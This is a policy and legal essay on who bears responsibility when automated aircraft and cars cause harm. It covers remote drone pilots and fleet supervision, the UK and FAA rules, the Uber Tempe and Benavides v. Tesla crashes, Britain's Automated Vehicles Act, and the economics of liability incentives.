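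Independent investigation makes the other conditions enforceable, because it can show that a crew had too little training or time. Under ICAO's Annex 13, accident investigations are meant only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. American law therefore keeps the investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Other countries separate investigations from legal proceedings less strictly, and the Japanese prosecutors used the official accident report against the MD-11's captain. Pilots who expect this have a reason to tell investigators less.

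AI would make an accident harder to investigate if the system could give different advice in the same situation, or had been updated since. ECA and IFALPA therefore want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what the system showed the pilot at any moment. Air France 447's flight recorders did not store everything on the co-pilot's display, so the BEA had to infer some of the guidance he had seen.

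## Aircraft with no pilot on board

The pilots of the 737 MAX had little time to work out what MCAS was doing, but they could feel the nose drop. A remote pilot controls the aircraft from the ground through a data link and can't feel it move, but often has the same legal responsibility as a captain on board. That responsibility is harder to justify when one person supervises 20 drones, and there is no pilot to assign it to when nobody can intervene in the flight.

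### The remote pilot in command

In the United States, the remote pilot in command of a small drone has a captain's responsibility and final authority. The UK definition of a remote pilot includes a person who only monitors an automatic flight while "remaining able to intervene and change its course at any time". *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, quotes this definition.

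Remote pilots have less information than pilots on board. In April 2006 the pilot of a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Nogales, Arizona, switched to a second console after the first one froze. The pilot had not checked the position of a lever that adjusted the camera on that console but controlled the fuel once the console was flying the aircraft. The lever was set to cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot saw the drone losing height but did not know why, whereas someone on board would probably have noticed that the engine had gone quiet. The drone crashed without injuring anyone. American investigators blamed the pilot for skipping a checklist and criticised the agency's supervision of its drone programme.

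Carrying passengers would make remote pilots responsible for more things they cannot see. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), a summary of the final report it published on 20 May, recommends giving the remote pilots of air taxis the duties of an airline captain. They would have to ensure that the aircraft is airworthy, the luggage is secure and the passengers are wearing seat belts, although ground staff or sensors might do the checking. If no crew were on board, a remote pilot could authorise one passenger to restrain another.

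The data link can also fail, in which case a drone follows a programmed plan, such as flying home or landing. The Law Gazette notes that because remotely piloted aircraft need some autonomy for such failures, one pilot could handle several aircraft. A pilot can't change the aircraft's course without the link, so on a literal reading of the UK definition, the drone then has no remote pilot. But a court would more likely hold the pilot responsible for any carelessness before the failure, and the company for the programmed plan. The Law Commission wants any future rules on switching between remote and autonomous flight to specify who is responsible before, during and after the switch.

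### One person, many aircraft

Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, and each needs attention 2% of the time. If those needs are independent, the chance that at least two drones need attention at any given moment is

1 − 0.98²⁰ − (20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹) ≈ 1 − 0.668 − 0.272 = 0.06, or 6%.

That is about 29 minutes in an eight-hour shift. The table shows how often a drone would have to wait with other fleet sizes and two people sharing the work.

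| Drones | One supervisor | Two supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 6% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 26% | 8% |
| 100 | 60% | 32% |

Real problems often have a shared cause, such as a storm. Suppose half of the 2% comes from weather that affects all 20 drones at once, and half from separate faults. Two or more drones then need attention at the same moment only about 2.7% of the time, but all 20 do 1% of the time. A second supervisor hardly helps in a storm, so the drones have to be able to land safely by themselves.

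If a drone crashes while its supervisor is dealing with another one, it is hard to call the supervisor careless. The company decided how many drones one person would watch, and it could have calculated the risk of this happening beforehand.

Existing rules mostly avoid the problem by limiting how many aircraft one pilot can command. American rules for small drones let a remote pilot command only one at a time, unless the FAA grants a waiver. The UK applies the same limit to the lowest-risk category of flights but not to those that need individual approval. In 2024 the Law Commission asked whether the concept of a remote pilot still works for a fleet, whether to cap the number of drones per person, and what extra safeguards pilots of several drones need. It also pointed out that drones flying in formation may be safer if the pilot cannot redirect them individually.

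The final report recommends clarifying that one person can legally be the pilot of several aircraft, if the regulator allows such flights. It rejects a fixed maximum, which "would risk being arbitrary", as quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*. The Civil Aviation Authority would instead set a limit for each operation. This seems right, because the safe number depends on how often the drones need help. If each drone in a fleet of 20 needed attention 0.2% of the time, a drone would be left waiting less than 0.1% of the time.

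The report still treats the supervisor as the pilot of every aircraft in the fleet. Some in the industry wanted a new role of "flight supervisor", but the Law Commission decided that anyone who can override the system, even only in exceptional cases, should count as a remote pilot. This gives each flight a responsible person, even if that person doesn't have time to override the system.

### The FAA's proposed Part 108

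American companies that want to fly drones beyond the operator's sight have had to rely on what the industry's trade association, AUVSI, calls "a patchwork of waivers and exemptions" in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*. In August 2025 the FAA proposed standard rules for these flights, known as Part 108, which would cover uses such as package delivery, farming and aerial surveys. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) gives the main limits as 400 feet above the ground and 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), including the load.

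Part 108 would move responsibility from an individual pilot to the operator, meaning the company or person that runs the flights. The operator would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators to monitor the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence, because the drones would largely fly themselves.

A delivery company with up to 100 active drones could apply for a permit, while larger or riskier operations would need a certificate and a formal safety management system. Manufacturers would have to declare that their drones meet accepted technical standards. The FAA could therefore hold a company responsible for understaffing its control room, without first having to find a pilot who made a mistake.

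The proposal would also require pilots of crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas. If a pilot buys a transmitter, drones can detect the aircraft and avoid it. But a pilot without one may not see a small drone in time to yield, so the rule is better for encouraging pilots to buy transmitters than for deciding who was careless after a collision.

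The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and that the FAA still had not issued it on 3 December. The legal deadline is 7 December. Operators need a waiver or exemption until a final rule takes effect, and that rule may differ from the proposal.

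### Who pays and who is punished in the UK

UK law already makes it easy for people on the ground to claim compensation. Under section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982, the owner of an aircraft is strictly liable for injury or damage on the ground caused by the aircraft in flight, or by anything that falls from it. If a delivery drone drops a parcel through a conservatory roof and the repair costs £8,000, the owner must pay for it even if its staff made no mistakes and its software worked correctly. In most American states, the homeowner would generally have to prove negligence.

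A victim's own negligence is a defence to a claim under section 76, though it is unclear whether it defeats the whole claim or only reduces it.

Someone who leases an aircraft from its owner takes over the owner's liability if the lease lasts more than 14 days and the owner employs none of the crew. The crew condition made sense when whoever employed the pilot controlled the flight. Suppose a supermarket leases drones for a month from a company whose software runs every flight without a crew. If a drone damaged a roof, the supermarket would be liable even though the leasing company controlled the drones. The Law Commission proposed in 2024 that liability should pass only if the lease also makes the person taking the aircraft responsible for operating it. This change is not among the 38 numbered recommendations in the 2026 summary, so the supermarket would still need an indemnity from the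 leasing company.

The Commission considers the strict liability rules for injured air passengers also suitable for aircraft without pilots, because passengers claim against the airline. It is less confident about claims against manufacturers and software designers. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers, but not designers, strictly liable for defective products, and its drafters did not have software in mind. Negligence is difficult but not impossible to prove against the maker of a complex aircraft system. After the Überlingen collision, Spanish courts held the makers of the collision avoidance system liable to victims' families, applying the law of two American states. The Commission began a separate review of product liability in 2025.

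Criminal liability is more closely tied to the pilot. A pilot who fails to take the best action to avoid a collision can commit an offence. Under Article 265 of the Air Navigation Order 2016, when somebody else breaks a safety rule, the pilot in command and the operator can both be treated as having broken it too, unless they prove that they did not consent and took proper care. The Law Commission finds the article too complicated, especially its defences, and recommends reform. It also wants drink and drug offences for the remote pilots of air taxis, and a hijacking offence that covers hackers who never board the aircraft.

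In a fully autonomous flight, no pilot can intervene. Current UK rules require the drone's operator to assign the pilot's duties to someone, including the duty to avoid collisions, but the Commission points out that there may be nobody able to perform them. It recommends requiring operators to use drones that can avoid collisions and stay within their authorised limits by themselves. The pilot's duty during the flight would become the operator's duty when choosing a drone, and an inspector could check compliance before anything goes wrong. Flight data recorders would be compulsory, since no pilot could describe what happened.

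The Law Commission thinks that most of the pilot's other responsibilities should also pass to the operator, but considers it too early to recommend this formally. It does not expect regulators to approve the most advanced AI for aircraft for at least a decade. The government was due to give an interim response within six months of the final report and must give a full one within a year.

### Can a company command an aircraft?

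Blanks, Cook and colleagues, in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control in the Age of Increasingly Autonomous* Flight, a white paper for the standards organisation ASTM, distinguish three ideas that the law usually combines in the pilot in command:

- authority, the power to make decisions or give orders
- responsibility, the duty to carry out a task
- accountability, the obligation to answer for what was done

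Software can have the authority to choose where a damaged drone lands and the responsibility for landing it there. But some argue that accountability has to stay with a person or an organisation, most logically the operator, which buys and configures the software. They compare this with an airline that sends an engine to an outside workshop and still has to answer for the repair.

The comparison is only partly convincing. An airline can inspect an engine and knows which standards the workshop should have met, but it may have no way to check how an AI system will respond to an unusual situation. Blanks and colleagues accept that the operator needs to understand how the automation makes decisions and be able to adjust it, and that manufacturers must define its limits. Their contributors include staff of the drone delivery company Wing and the air taxi developer Wisk, whose products depend on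 settling this question. The analysis does not cover legal liability.

Emergencies are the hardest case. American law lets the pilot in command, but not the operator, break flight rules in an emergency. Suppose a drone with a failing battery can reach only a crowded park or an empty field inside a no-fly zone. A pilot could choose the field and explain the decision afterwards. A company doesn't watch the flight as a pilot does, and it can't weigh up a situation that nobody foresaw.

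The reply is that a nominal pilot can't exercise judgment in an emergency either, because a pilot who is dealing with another drone may have only seconds to understand the problem and choose a landing place. Blanks and colleagues suggest that operators could write emergency actions in advance, including departures from the normal rules, and ask the regulator to approve them. The company would then exercise its judgment before the flight. Experts could also test and criticise an instruction before anyone relies on it, such as one to choose an empty field over a crowded park even if the field is in a no-fly zone.

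This reply is persuasive for small drones, because most emergencies are predictable and landing early is usually safe. It is weaker for an air taxi with four passengers, where an unforeseen problem could kill people and a programmed landing might be the wrong choice. An air taxi should have a remote pilot with enough time and information to make a real decision, which probably means that each pilot oversees very few aircraft.

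### Incentives when there is no pilot to blame

Strict liability gives a company a reason to employ enough supervisors. Suppose a fleet of 20 drones with one supervisor causes £100,000 of harm a year because drones have to wait for attention. A second supervisor costs £60,000 and, if the harm falls in line with the waiting time in the table, reduces the harm to about £12,000. A company that pays for all the harm would save about £88,000 in compensation, so it would hire the second supervisor. If half of the harm went uncompensated because victims could not prove negligence, the company would save only about £44,000 and would not hire the second supervisor.

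Removing the pilot affects penalties more than compensation, because employers already pay for the carelessness of pilots they employ. A company with 30 pilots can keep flying if the FAA suspends one of them, but not if the FAA suspends the company's permit. With no pilot to dismiss, the company also can't treat a dismissal as the solution to an accident caused by a frozen console or by one person supervising too many drones. It therefore has more reason to record near misses and to demand data and indemnities from the manufacturer.

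The operator may still look for a person to blame. Under Part 108, the obvious candidates would be the operations supervisor or a flight coordinator, who could become a new moral crumple zone. The UK definition creates a similar temptation, because an operator can keep someone as the legally responsible pilot even if that person is too busy to intervene. Regulators could counter this by testing how quickly supervisors respond when several drones need help at once, and basing the permitted fleet size on the results.

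Insurers could also influence fleet sizes through their prices. The Law Commission wants the government's review of drone insurance to consider flights in which one pilot is responsible for several aircraft, and insurers' access to data. An insurer with records of how often drones need attention could charge more for 50 drones per supervisor than for 20. Without those records, it would have to charge careful and careless operators much the same.

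## Automated cars from test vehicle to driverless service

Rules for pilotless aircraft are still mostly proposals, but automated cars have already killed people, and courts and legislators have had to decide who is legally responsible. Their decisions have depended on whether the car was a prototype, a product its owner had to supervise, or a vehicle with no driver.

Engineers classify automated cars on a scale of levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. At Level 4, the car needs no human help within set conditions, such as one part of a city.

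### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

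In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
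| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |

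Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking across the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian meant to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its safety drivers for such crossings, so it knew that they happened.

Uber added the one-second delay to stop false alarms from making the car brake violently, and it relied on the safety driver to react to real emergencies. But the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car was not designed to brake hard just to lessen the impact.

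Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance a little.

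While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. According to the streaming company's records, a television show was playing on her account throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

Uber had a camera pointing at the driver and could have noticed earlier, but it rarely checked the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Ten randomly chosen stills from that drive would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of her looking down. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car. It moved to one so that it could run more cars.

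The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Only the safety driver was charged

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked a neighbouring county to decide whether to charge the company. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why.

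A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone, and they blamed Uber for putting her in the car alone. The criminal record went to Vasquez, although Uber, her employer, had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported.

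The charge against Vasquez was defensible. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react, which is short but usually enough. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but the job did not quite require that.

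The difference between Vasquez's treatment and Uber's is harder to defend. The NTSB concluded that driver distraction was a typical effect of reliable automation and that Uber had not adequately prepared for it. Criminal law is poorly suited to this kind of failure, because several managers made the relevant decisions months before anyone died. The result resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although Vasquez had more power to prevent the crash than the term usually implies.

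### Benavides v. Tesla

The Uber car was a test vehicle run by its developer. Tesla sold Autopilot, a Level 2 system, to ordinary drivers and made them responsible for supervising it.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the system's 45 mph limit for that type of road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

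The pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), sets out the evidence on both sides. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and gave only a visual alert.

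The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's Autopilot had two design defects. The first was that drivers could switch it on in places it was not designed for. The owner's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a country road with junctions.

The second was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. The law firm WSHB notes that the monitoring relied mainly on force applied to the steering wheel, which does not show where a driver is looking. In the three months McGee owned the car, it shut him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times. He often stopped, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

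Tesla's marketing was also in evidence. Tesla had claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make its cars less safe. America's road safety regulator later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

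Tesla had good answers to some of this. No evidence showed that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. He admitted knowing that it was his job to stop at the junction. The victims' own experts accepted that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the judge also criticised the victims' lawyers for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

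The marketing evidence seems weaker than the evidence about the design. A jury has to guess how an advertisement affected McGee's beliefs, but Tesla's own records showed that he was ignoring its warnings, and Tesla could have prevented its software from engaging on that road.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida generally uses proportionate liability, so Tesla owed 33% of those losses, which came to $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with both.

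The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that in most states, a driver who is 67% at fault for a crash cannot recover anything from the manufacturer. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's carelessness reduced Tesla's share but did not defeat their claims.

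In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

Several groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not be punished for an accident that was mainly the driver's fault. That does not follow, because punitive damages concern how badly the company behaved, and a company can behave very badly and still cause only a third of an accident. A better argument is that Tesla warned drivers, and such conduct does not deserve punishment.

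The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, but the court in *The T.J. Hooper* rejected a similar defence from tug owners.

Florida's attorney general has asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court based the limit on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it would be about $128 million, and the total award would fall to about $170 million. If the court based it on the victims' whole loss, the limit would be $387 million and the award would stand.

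### Settlements and earlier wins

No later verdict has tested the same arguments, because Tesla has settled. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 by a car using Full Self-Driving, its more advanced Level 2 system (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled with the family of a California driver whose Model S had hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph. The judge in that case had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed claims over Musk's statements to proceed.

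Tesla won two jury trials in 2023, which Lambert (2026) overlooks in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* when writing that Tesla lost badly the one time it did not settle. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that jurors in one of those trials blamed the distracted driver because Tesla had given warnings. The plaintiffs in both trials had been in the Teslas, so *Benavides* may reflect how juries treat bystanders more than a change in their view of Autopilot.

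Drivers can also blame Autopilot for their own mistakes. In 2026 a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said Autopilot had been on, and the woman's family sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). But the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

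A driver who has to supervise the car can also face punishment. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter, in what was believed to be the first American felony case of this kind, according to NHPR.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to cars that do not need supervision. The government must authorise such a car before anyone can use it as self-driving in Great Britain. To pass the "self-driving test", the car must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road. The authorisation specifies which features pass, and where and in what circumstances.

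Every authorised car must have an **authorised self-driving entity**, usually its manufacturer or the software developer. The law firm Slaughter and May says this company is generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to satisfy the test. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car no longer does, and Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that a single traffic infraction can be grounds for either. The company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information.

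Some authorised features need a **user-in-charge**, a person in the car who is in a position to take control but is not driving. While the feature is on, that person commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car goes through a red light, the authorities deal with the company. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the car and being fit to drive.

The immunity can end with a **transition demand**, a signal that the person must take control within a set time. This period must be long enough for the person to prepare to drive, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. Someone who ignores the demand becomes responsible as a driver again, but the car must still be able to respond safely, for example by stopping.

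A car can also operate with no user-in-charge, as a driverless taxi would. A **licensed operator** then has to oversee the journey and respond to problems such as a breakdown. The passengers are not responsible for the driving, even if one of them has a licence and is sitting in the front.

The Act gives the government a way to hold a company responsible. No such way existed in Tempe, where the available criminal charges fitted an individual driver much better than Uber. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate accidents without assigning blame, much as aviation investigators do.

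Most of the system still depends on detailed regulations. According to Carrilho's summary, updated in September 2026, the government aims to put the Act fully into effect in 2027.

### Who pays after a crash in Britain

The compensation rules come from the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the car's insurer to compensate people injured by an authorised car that was driving itself. The victim has to prove that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

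Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes into a motorcyclist, whose injuries cost £400,000. The car's insurer pays the full amount. If the motorcyclist was speeding and a court finds him 25% at fault, the insurer pays £300,000. The user-in-charge can also claim for their own injuries, unless the accident happened entirely because they carelessly let the car drive itself when that was inappropriate.

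The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the motorcyclist, such as the manufacturer. To do so, it must prove negligence or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That is much harder than the motorcyclist's own claim, particularly because the 1987 Act covers software less clearly than the EU's revised directive does.

An owner who fails to install a safety-critical update, or who makes forbidden software changes, can lose cover for their own injuries. The insurer still pays other victims but can seek repayment from the owner.

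The arrangement leaves disputes about neural networks to the insurer and the manufacturer, which have lawyers and engineers, rather than to the victim. But if insurers find that recovering money from manufacturers usually costs more than it brings in, they will raise premiums instead. Car owners would then pay for software errors they cannot prevent, and the manufacturer would lose money only if the higher premiums made its cars harder to sell.

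### Traffic violations in California

For years, police in California could not ticket driverless taxis for traffic violations because the state's citations required a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a taxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, after an illegal U-turn. They told the company about the error instead of issuing a ticket.

Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The company must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), normally within 72 hours. The law attaches no fine to the notice, but the DMV, which issues the permits for driverless cars, can use the notices to spot patterns of noncompliance and restrict or suspend a company's permit.

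Issuing a notice for each violation makes more sense than fining the company. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 taxis drives 36 million miles a year and commits one traffic violation every 100,000 miles. At $300 each, the 360 fines would total $108,000, which the company could treat as a business expense. However, 360 notices might show that the cars misread one kind of junction, and a single software change could correct that error across the fleet.

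Permit suspension is a serious threat to a robotaxi company. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024.

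### How long does a handover take?

About 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe, the car alerted Vasquez that its self-driving system was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. The crash alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 mph, the car travels about 12 feet in that time.

The three-second figure is a single measurement of one trained driver. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a simulated car travelling at about 70 mph on a motorway, and asked them to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds when drivers had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

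In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control from automation. Drivers react faster in an emergency, but they have less time to understand what is happening.

These figures matter most for drivers who are allowed to look away from the road. The international rules for one type of Level 3 system give the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. That is enough for the median reader in the simulator, but not for the slowest participants. It would be unreasonable to hold a driver responsible from the moment an alert sounds, and Britain's immunity sensibly lasts until the transition period ends. The law firm Ashfords expects a company or insurer to remain responsible if the car issues a handover request in an unsafe situation.

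A Level 2 driver has a different task, because the car may not give any alert. The driver's fault therefore depends on how long an attentive person could have seen the danger. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, a car takes 11 seconds to cover that distance, so he had ample time to stop. The 1.65 seconds between Autopilot switching off and the impact were irrelevant to his fault, but they matter to Tesla's, because an alert that late cannot help a driver who has stopped paying attention.

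A short warning could also distort the accident record. If a system switches off just before impact, its manufacturer could say the crash happened under manual control. American regulators prevent this by requiring companies to report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

Asking only whether an attentive driver could have reacted is still too generous to manufacturers. As the NTSB noted, people supervising automation tend to become less attentive as it improves, like the recruiters with better hiring software, but the law still requires constant attention from a Level 2 driver.

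### The driver-assistance label

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. None of these precautions required a scientific breakthrough, which suggests that Uber could have taken them earlier. The end of its testing in Arizona and the damage to its reputation gave Uber much more reason to make these changes than Vasquez's conviction did, since she was the one on probation.

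The manufacturer of a car sold to the public can influence who is responsible for a crash by how it classifies the driving system. If it classifies the system as driver assistance, the owner has to supervise it and will usually bear most of the blame. Responsibility moves to the manufacturer if it classifies the same system as self-driving.

Suppose a carmaker's system contributes to $100 million of harm to bystanders a year. Cameras that track the driver's eyes and software that blocks unsuitable roads would cost $20 million and halve the harm. If the company sells the system as self-driving and pays for all the harm, the precautions reduce its costs from $100 million to $70 million. If it sells the system as driver assistance and pays 33%, as in *Benavides*, the precautions increase its costs from $33 million to $36.5 million, so it loses money by adding them even though they prevent $50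 million of harm.

Punitive damages can correct this, but erratically. The *Benavides* award would make Tesla pay almost twice the victims' total loss. If Tesla lost just over half of all such cases on the same terms and paid nothing in the others, it would pay roughly the full cost of the harm. Most cases end in confidential settlements, so outsiders can't tell how close Tesla's total payments come to that cost.

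Large punitive awards could also discourage the use of driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. Suppose a driverless fleet causes $4 million of harm a year where human drivers would have caused $10 million. With ordinary compensation alone, the fleet costs $6 million a year less. One $200 million punitive award every ten years would add an average of $20 million a year and make human drivers the cheaper option, even though they cause more harm.

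Britain's 2024 Act makes it an offence to market driver assistance as self-driving, so a carmaker that wants to advertise a car as self-driving must get it authorised and accept responsibility for it. American regulators have also put pressure on companies over their marketing. Tesla faced a possible halt to its California sales over its advertising of Autopilot but avoided it, according to Claims Journal coverage linked from *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

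Honest advertising will not remove the temptation completely, because a carmaker can describe its system modestly and still sell one that drives so smoothly that owners stop watching the road. Regulators could look at how people actually use the system. If the company's records show thousands of drivers with as many strikeouts as McGee, the company should have to limit the system or take responsibility for it, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

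Commercial pressure sometimes works in the opposite direction. An owner will pay more for a car that lets them read on the motorway, and a taxi company saves a driver's wages only if the car needs no driver. Waymo could not run its driverless service if it called its software driver assistance. The label appeals most to makers of private cars, because the owner is already in the driver's seat and supervises without pay.
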